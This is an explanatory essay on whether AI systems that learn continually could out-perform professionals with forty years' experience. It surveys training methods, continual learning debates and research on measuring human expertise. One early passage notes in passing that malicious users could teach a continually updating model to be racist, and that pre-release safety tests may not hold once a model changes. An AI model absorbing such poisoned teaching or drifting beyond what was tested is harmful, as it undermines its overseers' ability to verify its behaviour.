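# Whether an AI that keeps learning could become more expert than a professional with forty years of experience, and what evidence would show it

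## What is being claimed, and by whom?

AI researchers use "continual learning" to mean improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping useful earlier abilities. People do this throughout their working lives, but most AI systems in use in 2026 do it barely or not at all. Some prominent researchers expect AI systems to gain this ability and, as a result, to become more expert in many fields than any human practitioner, including veterans (professionals with about forty years in one occupation). Other researchers think AI may well overtake veterans without learning on the job.

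### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of web pages, books and articles. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and the training software adjusts the weights to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. The model's basic command of language and facts comes from this stage, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the field. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good answers, so that it responds to requests rather than just continuing the text.

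The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the goal as shifting from predicting the next token to maximising a reward. The model makes many attempts, and the software adjusts it so that the kinds of attempt that scored well become more likely. In the older method, described in an appendix to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and its scores serve as the reward. A newer method bases the reward on something a computer can check automatically, such as whether the answer to a maths puzzle is correct. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described this as the major new training stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

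A model normally stops learning when it is released, because developers freeze its weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) puts this down to the cost and complexity of continual updates. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, adds other reasons. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Malicious users could teach a model to be racist if it updated on everything they told it. The computer scientist Yejin Choi also pointed out that the results of safety tests run before release may no longer hold once a model has changed.

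A frozen model can still learn within a session by using the text it is currently reading. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. When a chatbot seems to remember a user from last month, it is usually reading notes from a separate database, as Transformer explains.

Some models are exceptions to the freeze. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, updates the model behind its autocomplete feature using data from its many users. Khurram Javed, an AI researcher interviewed in 2026 for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, accepts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient because everyone gets the same update and no single user can teach the model something specific to their own work. More radical approaches remain experimental. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*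 (2026) reported that a model edited its own weights and gained at most 6.6 percentage points on held-out maths problems, a result nobody had yet replicated.

A system capable of continual learning would learn from a mistake in March, perform better in April, and keep the improvement. People disagree about whether storing notes is enough for this or whether the system's weights must change. *Memento-Skills* describes a system that keeps its weights fixed and writes what it learns into an external library of skills, which it consults on later tasks. Richard Sutton, who was interviewed alongside Javed, would not count this as continual learning. When his interviewer mentioned that assistants store memories about their users, he replied that their weights never change. A broader definition that includes stored notes is more useful for the comparison with veterans, because a client does not care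 where an adviser's experience is stored as long as the advice improves. Whether notes can hold what a veteran knows is a separate and harder question.

### Silver and Sutton's "era of experience"

The best-known claim that AI could surpass human experts by learning from experience is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton. They forecast that such learning will bring, in many domains, "new capabilities that surpass those possessed by any human." Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning. Silver, his former student, worked on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go.

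They argue that what AI can learn from people is limited. Imitation can reproduce much of human competence, they say, but the supply of human data good enough to improve a strong system is running out, and it doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. In their view, relying on human raters is also limiting, because if an expert scores the system's proposal before anyone has tried it, the system cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They conclude that AI needs a source of data that improves as the system does, and that the system's own experience is such a source.

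Silver and Sutton give the agents they have in mind four characteristics (an agent here is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal):

- They live in long streams of experience, where a chatbot has short, separate conversations. A health agent might follow someone's sleep and diet for months and adjust its advice.
- They act on and observe the world directly, e.g. by running code, pointing a telescope or operating laboratory equipment, in addition to exchanging text with people.
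- Their rewards come from consequences. A language tutor's reward might be the student's exam results, where today a teacher's opinion of the lesson plan would serve.
- They plan and reason about their experience in ways that need not copy human thought. One method is to learn a model of the world that predicts what each action will lead to.

Silver and Sutton illustrate the last item with a thought experiment. A system trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have reasoned about physics in theistic terms, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People got past each of these views by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their ideas, and Silver and Sutton think an AI would have to do the same.

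Their evidence comes mostly from games and mathematics. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. These cases are strong evidence that practice can take a system beyond its human examples when a computer can judge every attempt quickly and easily, but much weaker evidence about law or medicine. Silver and Sutton grant that earlier systems of this kind never moved beyond closed simulations to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect this to change because agents can now operate computers and because the world is full of measurable signals such as costs, error rates and exam results. That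 expectation is reasonable, but no experiment in the essay tests it on a profession. They also concede that gaining experience in the physical world takes time, as it does in a drug trial.

The ceiling Silver and Sutton describe is existing human knowledge as a whole, and one veteran holds only a small part of that. A model trained on the writings of thousands of tax specialists might outperform any one of them using only knowledge that people already had. So even if the ceiling is real, an AI could surpass the veteran long before reaching it, with no on-the-job learning.

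Sutton later went further in the Sequoia Capital interview, dismissing the idea that PhD-level expertise could come from something that no longer learns. His reason is what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is so much more complex than any mind that all knowledge of it is a rough approximation, which has to be re-tuned to the part of the world one is working in. Sutton and Silver, who wrote the 2025 essay, now both have a financial stake in this view. Fortune (2026) reported that Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and The Decoder quotes his aim of an "endlessly learning superintelligence". Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously.

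### Patel's complaint

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, came to the subject as a frustrated user. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can), Patel (2025) reports spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. He had them rewrite transcripts, pick out clips and co-write essays, and rated them five out of ten. The score bothered him less than the lack of improvement. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what the audience liked and how the work could go faster, but he had no comparable way to help a model improve.

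Patel compares correcting a model through written instructions to teaching the saxophone through notes passed from one student to the next. Each student makes a single attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. No student learns the instrument this way, however good the notes get. Patel did find that a model improved within a session. After he had rewritten several of its paragraphs, its suggestions for the next one became useful, but it lost that grasp of his taste when the session ended. Summaries did not reliably preserve what a model had learned. His coding assistant would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary of their session had left out the reason for it.

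This is one person's experience, with models from the first half of 2025, on tasks that depend heavily on taste. The scores will have become outdated sooner than the complaint, which applies to any model that developers deploy frozen, however capable. Two replies questioned how much the missing ability to learn on the job matters. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that models without it could still transform the economy, since people would build around what the models can do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply appears with the essay at Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), guessed that simple fine-tuning plus a little reinforcement learning would fix the podcast tasks, and that something other than the lack of on-the-job learning holds AI back on most useful work. He expected AI to reach very high performance through the volume of its training, while still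 needing far more examples than a person does.

Patel still holds his view, though he now gives more attention to the opposing case. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), he considers whether a model could hold six months of work in the text it reads, which would make changes to the weights unnecessary. He doubts that this would scale, and compares current models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to do an internship.

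In 2025, Patel imagined hiring an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his channel as well as a person would in the same time. That standard is well below a veteran's expertise. His argument for superhuman ability relies instead on pooling what many copies of the AI learn in different jobs.

### One forecast, several claims

Predictions that AI will out-learn experienced people differ first in scope. In 2019 the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, published an article suggesting that continual learning might give "gray hair a pay cut" in one line of work. Yu Su, a professor at Ohio State University, proposes that effective learning can produce unbounded expertise from bounded intelligence, and he does not tie the idea to a particular occupation. He also runs NeoCognition, where he works on agents and continual learning (AI Engineer, 2026). Silver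 and Sutton write of "many domains". A claim about a whole occupation is much harder to satisfy than a claim about one task, and a claim about most occupations is harder still. In his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that no fixed list of skills adds up to even a single job. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Developers could train a model to do that, but they would have to train it again for the next laboratory, which prepares its slides differently, and again for the next small task.

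The claim also depends on whether the AI is compared with a typical veteran or the best one in the field. Patel argues in the same essay that top performers contribute a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. Comparing AI with the median worker therefore makes it look more valuable than it is. A veteran who also uses AI may be even harder to surpass, and is probably the most realistic comparison, since experienced professionals can buy the same software as everyone else.

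"Forty years" is shorthand for a full career, from one's mid-twenties to one's mid-sixties. It is not an established threshold, and none of these authors has shown that anything special happens to expertise at that point. The figure describes only the human side of the comparison and doesn't give people and machines a common scale. Forbus, in a chapter for the OECD, cites an estimate that a person would have to live about 6,800 years to see as much Go as AlphaGo did.

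The last difference is about cause. An AI might be better than veterans for any number of reasons, but that would confirm the view that continual learning takes a system past them only if the AI was better because it learned on the job.

Suppose that an AI system has spent a year preparing tax returns for small businesses at one firm, keeping what it learns. The firm then gives it a fresh batch of returns, gives the same batch to a group of tax advisers with about forty years in practice, and counts the percentage that the tax authority accepts without correction. It also runs a frozen control, i.e. the same AI with no memory of the year and no updates. Here are two ways it could turn out, with invented numbers:

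| | AI after a year | Frozen control | Typical veteran | Best veteran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 94 | 93 | 85 | 96 |
| Outcome B | 94 | 80 | 85 | 96 |

In both outcomes, the AI beats the typical veteran by nine points. In outcome A, it was eight points ahead on its first day and gained one point from the year of experience, which would not surprise Greenblatt. In outcome B, it began five points behind and overtook the typical veteran because of what it had learned, which is much closer to what Sutton has in mind. Without the frozen control, nobody could tell the two outcomes apart.

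Either outcome would confirm that the AI is better than the typical veteran at this one task, though the best veteran is still ahead in both. The firm did not test a veteran working with the AI, who might have scored 98. Preparing returns is also only part of a tax adviser's job. Advisers also plan the sale of family businesses, argue with the tax authority and work out what nervous clients have failed to mention. Patel made a similar distinction in his forecasts. He gave even odds that AI would handle his company's taxes from start to finish by 2028, but gave the same odds to human-like learning in any white-collar job only by 2032.

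In an intermediate case, the developer might have put the AI through a million simulated tax returns before releasing it, rewarding each correct one. The AI would have learned from experience, much as AlphaProof did, and Silver and Sutton could fairly claim some of the credit. But it would not have learned on the job, so its frozen control would score just as well. Conversely, an AI that climbed from 60 to 80 over its year at the firm would be an impressive continual learner but still worse at tax returns than the typical veteran.

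## What makes one practitioner more expert than another?

The tax firm in the example above compared advisers by the percentage of returns that the tax authority accepted without correction. Clients rarely have that number, so they go by years in practice, qualifications or a friend's recommendation. Researchers who study experts have often relied on the same signs. They have also checked how far experts agree with one another and how consistently each expert answers the same question. All of these measures can rank people wrongly. An AI system with no career, licence or colleagues fails several of them by default, but it can score perfectly on consistency even if its answers are poor.

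### Years, credentials and reputation

Years of experience are the easiest thing to count, and many studies treat anyone with ten years in a job as an expert. Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, traces this habit to research on famous musicians and chess players. Ten years was an average, and people vary in how much practice they need. Hoffman adds that people rarely spend all their time at work on the task itself, and that a person can become competent and then stop improving. So even if performance rises with experience on average, years alone don't show which of two practitioners is better.

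Credentials show that someone once passed a threshold, but they don't show which of the people who passed it are more expert. People can also hold a professional position or a coveted credential without the competence that other experts would expect. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls them "reputational experts", according to *Expertise and Society*, a post on a philosophy blog.

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested how well specialists can judge one another's ability, which they should be able to do better than a licensing board. The study involved 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants briefly described their careers to one another, in some cases for only about a minute. Each then privately scored everyone in the group, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on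 how well they would answer questions in their field. Finally, they all estimated five to ten quantities that the researchers already knew.

People agreed closely about who would do well. Their scores for themselves correlated with their colleagues' scores for them at between 0.68 and 0.94 (a correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated). In every workshop, people with more years of experience got higher scores from their peers. But the scores were a poor guide to accuracy. In the first round of answers, their correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.39 to −0.22, where a negative value means that people with higher scores were less accurate. The correlation was not statistically significant in any workshop, either in that round or in a second round held after a discussion.

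The groups were small, and with 20 people a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. In most of the workshops, the better-regarded specialists came slightly closer to the truth. The results make a strong link between reputation and accuracy unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest one. Estimating quantities is also only part of what a vet or an ecologist does.

Unlike tests, nomination can cover rare events. Hoffman describes a project at American electric utilities that were about to lose many of their senior staff to retirement. Managers identified the people others turned to for particular problems, including those who could repair a unit that fails about once in ten years. Nobody could have collected performance scores for such a rare repair. The managers had presumably seen or heard about the repairs, which may make their choices more reliable than ratings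 based on a one-minute introduction, although Burgman and colleagues got much the same results in workshops where most people knew one another. Hoffman recommends combining at least two, and ideally three, of five kinds of evidence: career history, licences and achievements, performance on familiar tasks, who asks whom for help, and detailed study of what the person knows.

### Agreement and consistency

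The fields where people most want experts often lack right answers. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out that this is why people need experts in the first place. For example, it is hard to say what outcome would show how good a magistrate's sentence was.

One way to rank practitioners without knowing the right answer is to measure how close each comes to the profession's average answer. This works when most practitioners are competent and their errors fall in different directions. It fails when they share a mistake, perhaps because they all learned the same shortcut. It also penalises anyone who is right when the profession is wrong, including an AI that has discovered something its human colleagues missed. Silver and Sutton see this problem in relying on human raters.

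In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure that needs neither right answers nor other people's opinions. They reasoned that good judges respond differently to different cases, and respond in the same way when the same case comes round again. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, combines the two:

CWS = variance between different cases ÷ variance between repeat ratings of the same case

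Suppose a tax adviser rates five returns from 0 to 20 for the risk that the tax authority will correct them. A few weeks later, she rates the same five again with the names removed.

| Return | First rating | Second rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| D | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| E | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Her overall average is 10. The averages for the five returns differ from it by 3, 3, 1, 2 and 3 points, and the squares of those differences total 32. Each average rests on two ratings, so doubling the 32 to 64 and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of returns) gives a variance between cases of 16. The variance on repeats is the average of half the squared gap between the two ratings of each return. Those five figures are 8, 8, 2, 2 and 0, and their average is 4. Her index is 16 divided by 4, or 4. Someone rating at random would tend to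 score around 1.

This calculation doesn't use the tax authority's findings. If return A was the riskiest and return E the safest, the adviser had the order backwards, but her index is still 4. A colleague who judges risk by the thickness of the file, which has nothing to do with the risk, could score higher. If his ratings also have a variance of 16 between cases but a variance of only 1 on repeats, his index is 16. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) accept this limitation in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, describing a high index as necessary for expertise but not sufficient, because a judge who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature will also get one.

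Weiss and colleagues tested the index on two tasks where they could measure accuracy directly. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from nine positions. People's rank on the index correlated with their rank on accuracy at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting. Closeness to the group's average answer did better, at 0.70 and 0.89, but the group average was unusually trustworthy here because most people can add and all of these golfers could putt. A study of simulated air traffic control that they cite is more favourable to the index. As trainees practised, their index kept rising after the number of accidents had stopped falling, which suggests that it can pick up improvements that a cruder score misses.

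Software that always gives the same output for the same input has no variance on repeats, so its index has no upper limit as long as it rates some cases differently from others, however bad its ratings are. Learning, however, can lower the index. If the adviser realises in March that she has been misjudging one kind of return, she will rate it differently than she did in January, and the correction will reduce her index. Weiss and colleagues note that anyone using the index has to assume that ratings made at different times are comparable. A system that is supposed to change with experience meets that assumption only over periods when it isn't learning.

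### Scores based on results

Outcome measures, which score people on what happened, avoid most of these problems where they are available, but they take some care to use. In real casework, nobody can be certain who left a fingerprint, so *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of prints whose source was known. Forty-four fingerprint examiners and 44 novices each judged 24 difficult pairs, half of them from the same finger. The examiners were right 83% of the time and the novices 59%.

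Most of that gap came from pairs that did not match. Novices wrongly declared a match for 52% of these pairs, and examiners for 12%. The groups differed much less on true matches, of which novices recognised 70% and examiners 77%. An overall percentage doesn't show this difference, which matters because a false match could help convict an innocent person. Overall percentages are even more misleading when the thing to be detected is rare. In an example from Robson and colleagues, a doctor who tells every patient that they are healthy will be right 99% of the time about a disease that affects 1% of people. Reporting errors separately for sick and healthy people solves this problem.

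Scores can also be too coarse. The golfers made about 500 putts between them and only four stopped on the target, so counting successes would hardly have separated the players, but measuring how far each ball stopped from the target did. A raw score also ignores the difficulty of the cases, so a surgeon who accepts the sickest patients may have a worse survival rate than a less able colleague. Hoffman explains that weather services adjust for difficulty by giving each forecaster a "skill score", which is the improvement over a forecast based only on the local climate record, so a forecaster in a desert gets little credit for predicting another dry day.

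Despite these difficulties, results have the best claim to be the standard, because people care about the other measures mainly as guides to results. Several definitions of expertise are based on performance. *Who's the Best?*, a paper in Applied Cognitive Psychology, defines the experts in any field as its best performers. Grundmann, in *Experts*, also describes them as top performers, but adds that they owe this to talent and rigorous training. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, include superior and reproducible performance in their definition and warn against making a particular way of reasoning the standard. If these definitions are right, an AI that reliably got better results than veterans across the work of an occupation would be more expert than they are, even without a career behind it.

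Other writers think expertise involves more than performance. Their arguments could support the conclusion that AI will be unable to match veterans' performance, or the quite different conclusion that it could match or exceed their performance and still not deserve to be called an expert.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. For example, you can recognise a friend in a crowd without being able to explain how. This know-how, called tacit knowledge, is a large part of what people mean when they say a veteran's experience is irreplaceable.

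An essay on Nintil, a blog about science, gives some examples from laboratories. Fogbank is a material used in nuclear weapons. Engineers who tried to make it again decades later needed years and millions of dollars, even though they had the original instructions and could talk to people who had worked on the project. An impurity turned out to be essential, and nobody on the original team had known about it. In another case, physicists trying to reproduce Soviet measurements on sapphire crystals learned that a Soviet researcher greased the thread in the apparatus by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. They then found by trial and error that only some people's skin produced the right grease.

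If experts cannot write down everything they know, an AI trained only on their writing will miss some of it. But people learn tacit skills by seeing many examples, trying things and finding out what works, rather than from explanations. The Nintil essay argues that a learner could acquire a good deal of tacit knowledge from a large library of experts at work, even if the experts never put their skill into words. A cook may be unable to say exactly when a quiche is done, but someone who watches enough quiches come out of the oven can learn to tell. This is a hypothesis about human learners, and the evidence for it is indirect, such as the way children pick up language.

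The same reply applies to machines, and the evidence for it is better there. AlphaZero surpassed strong Go players by learning from the results of its own games, without anyone first having to turn those players' judgement into rules. Its skill is in its weights, and no one can read that skill off as a set of instructions, so in that respect AlphaZero resembles Polanyi's expert. Tacit knowledge therefore gives no general reason to think that AI could not perform better than human experts, or to call its performance something other than expertise.

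It does suggest where an AI will struggle. A skill can be learned from examples only if it leaves an observable trace. The Nintil essay points out that a video of someone meditating teaches very little about how to meditate. An experienced nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse might depend on skin colour or a smell that the hospital doesn't record, and a system given only the records could not learn it from any number of patients. A system with a camera and other sensors might learn it, if it were also given each patient's outcome. The Fogbank case suggests that experiments can sometimes uncover what no veteran knows.

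Some knowledge that seems tacit is just unpublished. The essay's author helped design a study of ageing in mice, and had to ask to find out that other researchers had used all-female groups because they expected the males of that strain to be too aggressive. They could have written this down but hadn't. The difficulty for a newcomer, whether human or AI, is knowing what to ask.

### Intuition and the Dreyfus stages

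The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, developed a theory of how people become skilled. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) gives a sympathetic account of its current form, and Rousse has written on the theory with Stuart Dreyfus. A novice nurse follows a checklist of things anyone could recognise, such as whether a vital sign has crossed a threshold. An advanced beginner starts to notice patterns from earlier cases. A competent nurse chooses a plan that determines which details matter, and becomes emotionally involved in whether it works. A proficient nurse sees at once what matters but still has to think about what to do. An expert usually knows what to do as well, without deliberating. Some people go on to a sixth stage, mastery, in which they experiment to extend what they can do by intuition.

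The Dreyfus brothers used this account to criticise the "expert systems" of the 1980s, programs built from rules that human specialists had stated. If experts don't work by following rules, writing down more rules will not reproduce what they do. This was a strong objection to those programs, but it is much weaker against a neural network, which can learn to respond to patterns that nobody has stated.

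Psychologists also dispute whether the Dreyfus theory is right about people. Fernand Gobet argues that experts use stored patterns to guide a selective search through possible moves, and that the theory badly underestimates how much they analyse. Rousse and Scapini reply that the theory leaves room for experts to step back and deliberate when they need to.

Whoever is right, the theory is about how people reach good decisions. A system that recognised deteriorating patients earlier than experienced nurses, with fewer false alarms, would be performing better even if it worked in a completely different way. Insisting that expertise requires human-like intuition is what Larrick and Feiler see as dangerous. The theory would imply a limit on AI performance only if a learner without emotional involvement could not get beyond the competent stage, and that limit should show up in the results.

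### Talking about a job and doing it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as its practitioners do. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may learn to discuss their experiments fluently without being able to run one.

Language models may have only the second ability, since they learned mainly from what people wrote. A high score on a tax law exam, or a conversation that impresses a tax adviser, doesn't show that a system can get a hundred messy returns accepted. The two abilities are harder to separate in professions where much of the work is talking and writing, and an AI that can use the same software as its human colleagues can do more of the work itself. A system that does the work and gets better results has contributory expertise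 in the ordinary sense of the term.

Tacit knowledge may be an obstacle for an AI. According to the Nintil essay, Collins and Evans define it as a deep understanding that people gain only through social immersion in a group that already has it. An AI that attends a firm's meetings and reads its messages gets some immersion, but it misses the conversation in the car after a difficult client meeting. How much this matters has to be tested, and it probably differs between occupations. If immersion is essential to the work, a system without it will make mistakes that an insider would avoid.

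### Answering for the work

Rousse and Scapini's own argument is about judgement and responsibility. By judgement they mean the ability to see what is worth doing in a particular case and why, including when to depart from the usual standards. They also see professional work as a series of promises. Someone who delivers software promises that it will do what the client needs, and that they will repair it, listen to complaints and make amends if it fails.

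Their main example is an accountant at a restaurant chain, whom they call Maya. She had fifteen years of experience in restaurant accounting but had never used the data software her managers wanted for a new revenue system. She built the system with ChatGPT, which sometimes gave her figures for the whole fiscal year when she had asked for particular days. She caught these errors by checking against accounts she already understood. The case, which comes from one author's consulting work, shows how domain experience can make an unreliable tool useful, but an AI that made fewer errors would need less checking.

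Responsibility is harder to address by improving the AI. Rousse and Scapini grant that whether AI could ever show enough competence in its dealings with people is "ultimately an empirical question." But they maintain that, however capable AI becomes, people cannot hand over this responsibility completely unless they are willing to drop out of conversations about their own concerns.

Listening to a nervous client, noticing what he has left out and correcting a mistake are all skills, and a researcher could measure how well an AI performs them. Being the party that made the promise is a status that depends on law and custom, and an AI can't gain it by preparing better tax returns. Junior advisers already do work that goes out under a partner's signature. An AI might do that work better than any partner and still need one to sign it. Rousse and Scapini therefore give a good reason to doubt that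 better performance would make an AI a full replacement for a professional, but no reason to think it couldn't perform better. Most people would probably still call it expert at the tasks, just as they might call a retired surgeon an expert although she no longer takes responsibility for patients.

### Expertise in one workplace

In *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise*, Yu Su (2026) describes a different shortage, which he thinks AI can remedy. He defines intelligence as the capacity to reason through unfamiliar problems using the information available, and expertise as competence accumulated in a particular setting, which lets someone act reliably, efficiently and with judgement there. He argues that the modern economy consists of millions of "micro-worlds." Two companies may use the same software but configure it differently, and each has its own constraints and exceptions. When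 scheduling a meeting, an experienced assistant looks for a gap in everyone's calendar but also knows who has the authority to move whose appointments, and which meeting is really urgent.

Su calls a model that gains intelligence without accumulating this kind of experience the "world's smartest novice." It can attempt almost anything, but it has to search through many possible approaches each time, while an expert already knows which ones are likely to work and what information to look for. Su treats intelligence and expertise as largely independent, and sees continual learning as the way for an intelligent model to become an expert.

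Su's argument predicts that a frozen model will do worse than it could in any workplace with its own habits, and that learning on the job will close the gap, as in outcome B of the tax example. AI could still outperform veterans if he is right. His talk was conceptual, though, and presented no measurements of how independent intelligence and experience are. His company's business also depends on the two being different. A capable enough model might work out a firm's habits from its files and messages in an afternoon, in which case intelligence would replace much of the experience.

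Forty years in tax gives an adviser a great deal of knowledge that she can use at any firm, such as how the tax authority tends to respond to an unusual claim. But if she joins a new firm, she won't know at first which clients send their receipts late or why one family's accounts include an extra company. An AI that has worked there for a year could handle those clients better than she does and an unusual claim worse, so which of them is more expert may depend on whose returns they are given.

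## How much better do people get over forty years of work?

A tax adviser with forty years in practice is almost certainly better than she was in her first month, but it is much less certain that she is better than she was after ten years. Researchers have compared the death rates of patients treated by younger and older doctors, followed psychotherapists for years, and added up the hours that musicians and chess players spend practising. In the most closely studied professions, the later decades of a career seem to bring little measurable improvement, and in hospital medicine the oldest doctors have somewhat worse results than their younger colleagues. Experience seems to help more in surgery, at least up to a point.

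### Fast gains and slow ones

People who repeat a task usually improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Psychologists describe the typical curve with the power law of practice. For the time a task takes, the formula is:

T = A × N^(−b)

N is the amount of practice so far, A is the time the task takes when N is 1, and b sets how fast the learner improves. Suppose the adviser needs 100 minutes for a standard return at the end of her first year, does the same number of returns every year, and has a b of 0.32. Each doubling of her experience then cuts the time by about a fifth.

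| Years in practice | Minutes per return |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 8 | 51 |
| 16 | 41 |
| 32 | 33 |
| 40 | 31 |

By her eighth year, she has cut 49 minutes from the time she takes per return. She cuts only another 20 minutes over the next 32 years, including about 15 seconds in the fortieth. A colleague with eight years in practice is therefore much closer to her final speed than to a beginner's.

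These numbers are invented. The law also describes a task that stays the same, and most jobs change. The adviser may move on to more complicated clients, or the government may rewrite the rules, and each new task starts a new learning curve. So the law predicts diminishing returns on any one routine task, but not how much a person improves over a whole career.

### Practice and ordinary work

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson argued that years of activity matter less than how people spend them. In 1993 he and his colleagues reported that the best violinists at a music academy had averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice by the age of 20, compared with about 7,800 for good violinists and 4,600 for the least accomplished group. They called the valuable kind "deliberate practice". In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) set strict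 conditions for it. A qualified teacher chooses a goal for the individual student, who must be able to picture what success would be like. The student then works on an exercise that gives immediate feedback, and repeats it with corrections. They call doing one's job as the demands come in "naïve practice". By that standard, an adviser could work for forty years and do hardly any deliberate practice.

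Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants to test how far practice accounts for differences in skill. They defined practice loosely, as any structured activity meant to improve performance. In their corrected figures, which appear in Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, practice explained 14% of the variance in performance overall. (At 100%, you could predict each person's performance exactly from their hours of practice, and at 0% the hours would be no help.) The share was 24% for games, 23% for music, 20% for sport, 5% for education and 1% for professions.

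The figure for professions comes from only seven results in the original analysis, covering 321 people, which is too few to rule out a modest link. It also concerns differences between people, which Hambrick and colleagues emphasise can be a poor guide to how much each person has improved. They cite a student who could repeat about seven random digits at the start of an experiment and 79 after more than 200 hours of training. If everyone in a group improved that much but some needed far fewer hours than others, hours of training would only weakly predict who was best. Something similar happens in chess, where players at one Argentine club reported needing anywhere from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice to reach master level.

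Ericsson and Harwell objected that many of the 88 studies had measured the wrong thing. When they kept only results that met their criteria, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after they adjusted for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues answered this kind of criticism by documenting how Ericsson's definition had shifted. In an earlier commentary, Ericsson had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he had once cited as support for his theory. The stricter criteria are reasonable if the aim is to find the best way to train, but they leave a small and unusual set of studies. The dispute matters less for the comparison with veterans than the size of the numbers suggests, because neither side claims that years at work are enough to make someone an expert.

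Practice also explained more of the variance in more predictable activities. In the original analysis, the figure was 24% for highly predictable activities such as running, 12% for moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency. The later correction may have changed these figures slightly, but the pattern fits what other researchers have found about the conditions in which people learn from experience.

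### Doctors

Medicine has the most evidence on long careers, and the best-known review of it is discouraging. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covered 62 evaluations, published between 1966 and mid-2004, of how doctors' age or years in practice related to their knowledge or the quality of their care. A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), covered studies from June 2004 to November 2020 and had very different results.

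| Results for more experienced doctors | 2005 review | 2021 review |
|---|---|---|
| Worse on some or all measures | 45 (73%) | 14 (22%) |
| No association | 13 (21%) | 22 (35%) |
| Better on some or all measures | 2 (3%) | 27 (43%) |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 (3%) | no separate count |

Part of the reason may be what the earlier studies measured. Of the 62 evaluations in the 2005 review, 55 tested doctors' knowledge or checked whether they followed recommended practice. All 12 studies of knowledge found that it declined with experience. In one of them, doctors under 40 were more likely to know which treatments improve survival after a heart attack, and less likely to believe in a treatment that trials had discredited. Such tests favour people who trained recently. They show that many experienced doctors had fallen behind, which is a real failing, but they can't measure anything that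 experience adds beyond the guidelines.

Only seven evaluations in the 2005 review measured patient outcomes. Choudhry and colleagues thought the strongest was a study of 39,007 patients hospitalized with heart attacks and treated by 4,546 doctors. After adjustment for severity of illness, mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had left medical school, but the standard error was 0.27%, so the evidence for a rise was borderline. In another study in the review, which measured whether 454 doctors gave appropriate care, those with 6 to 15 years in practice did best.

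The 2021 review found the clearest benefit from experience in safety outcomes, particularly in surgery, and no firm evidence of a benefit in other aspects of quality. Both reviews counted results without pooling them, so a small survey could carry as much weight as a large study of deaths. Together, they don't support a general rule that doctors get better or worse with experience.

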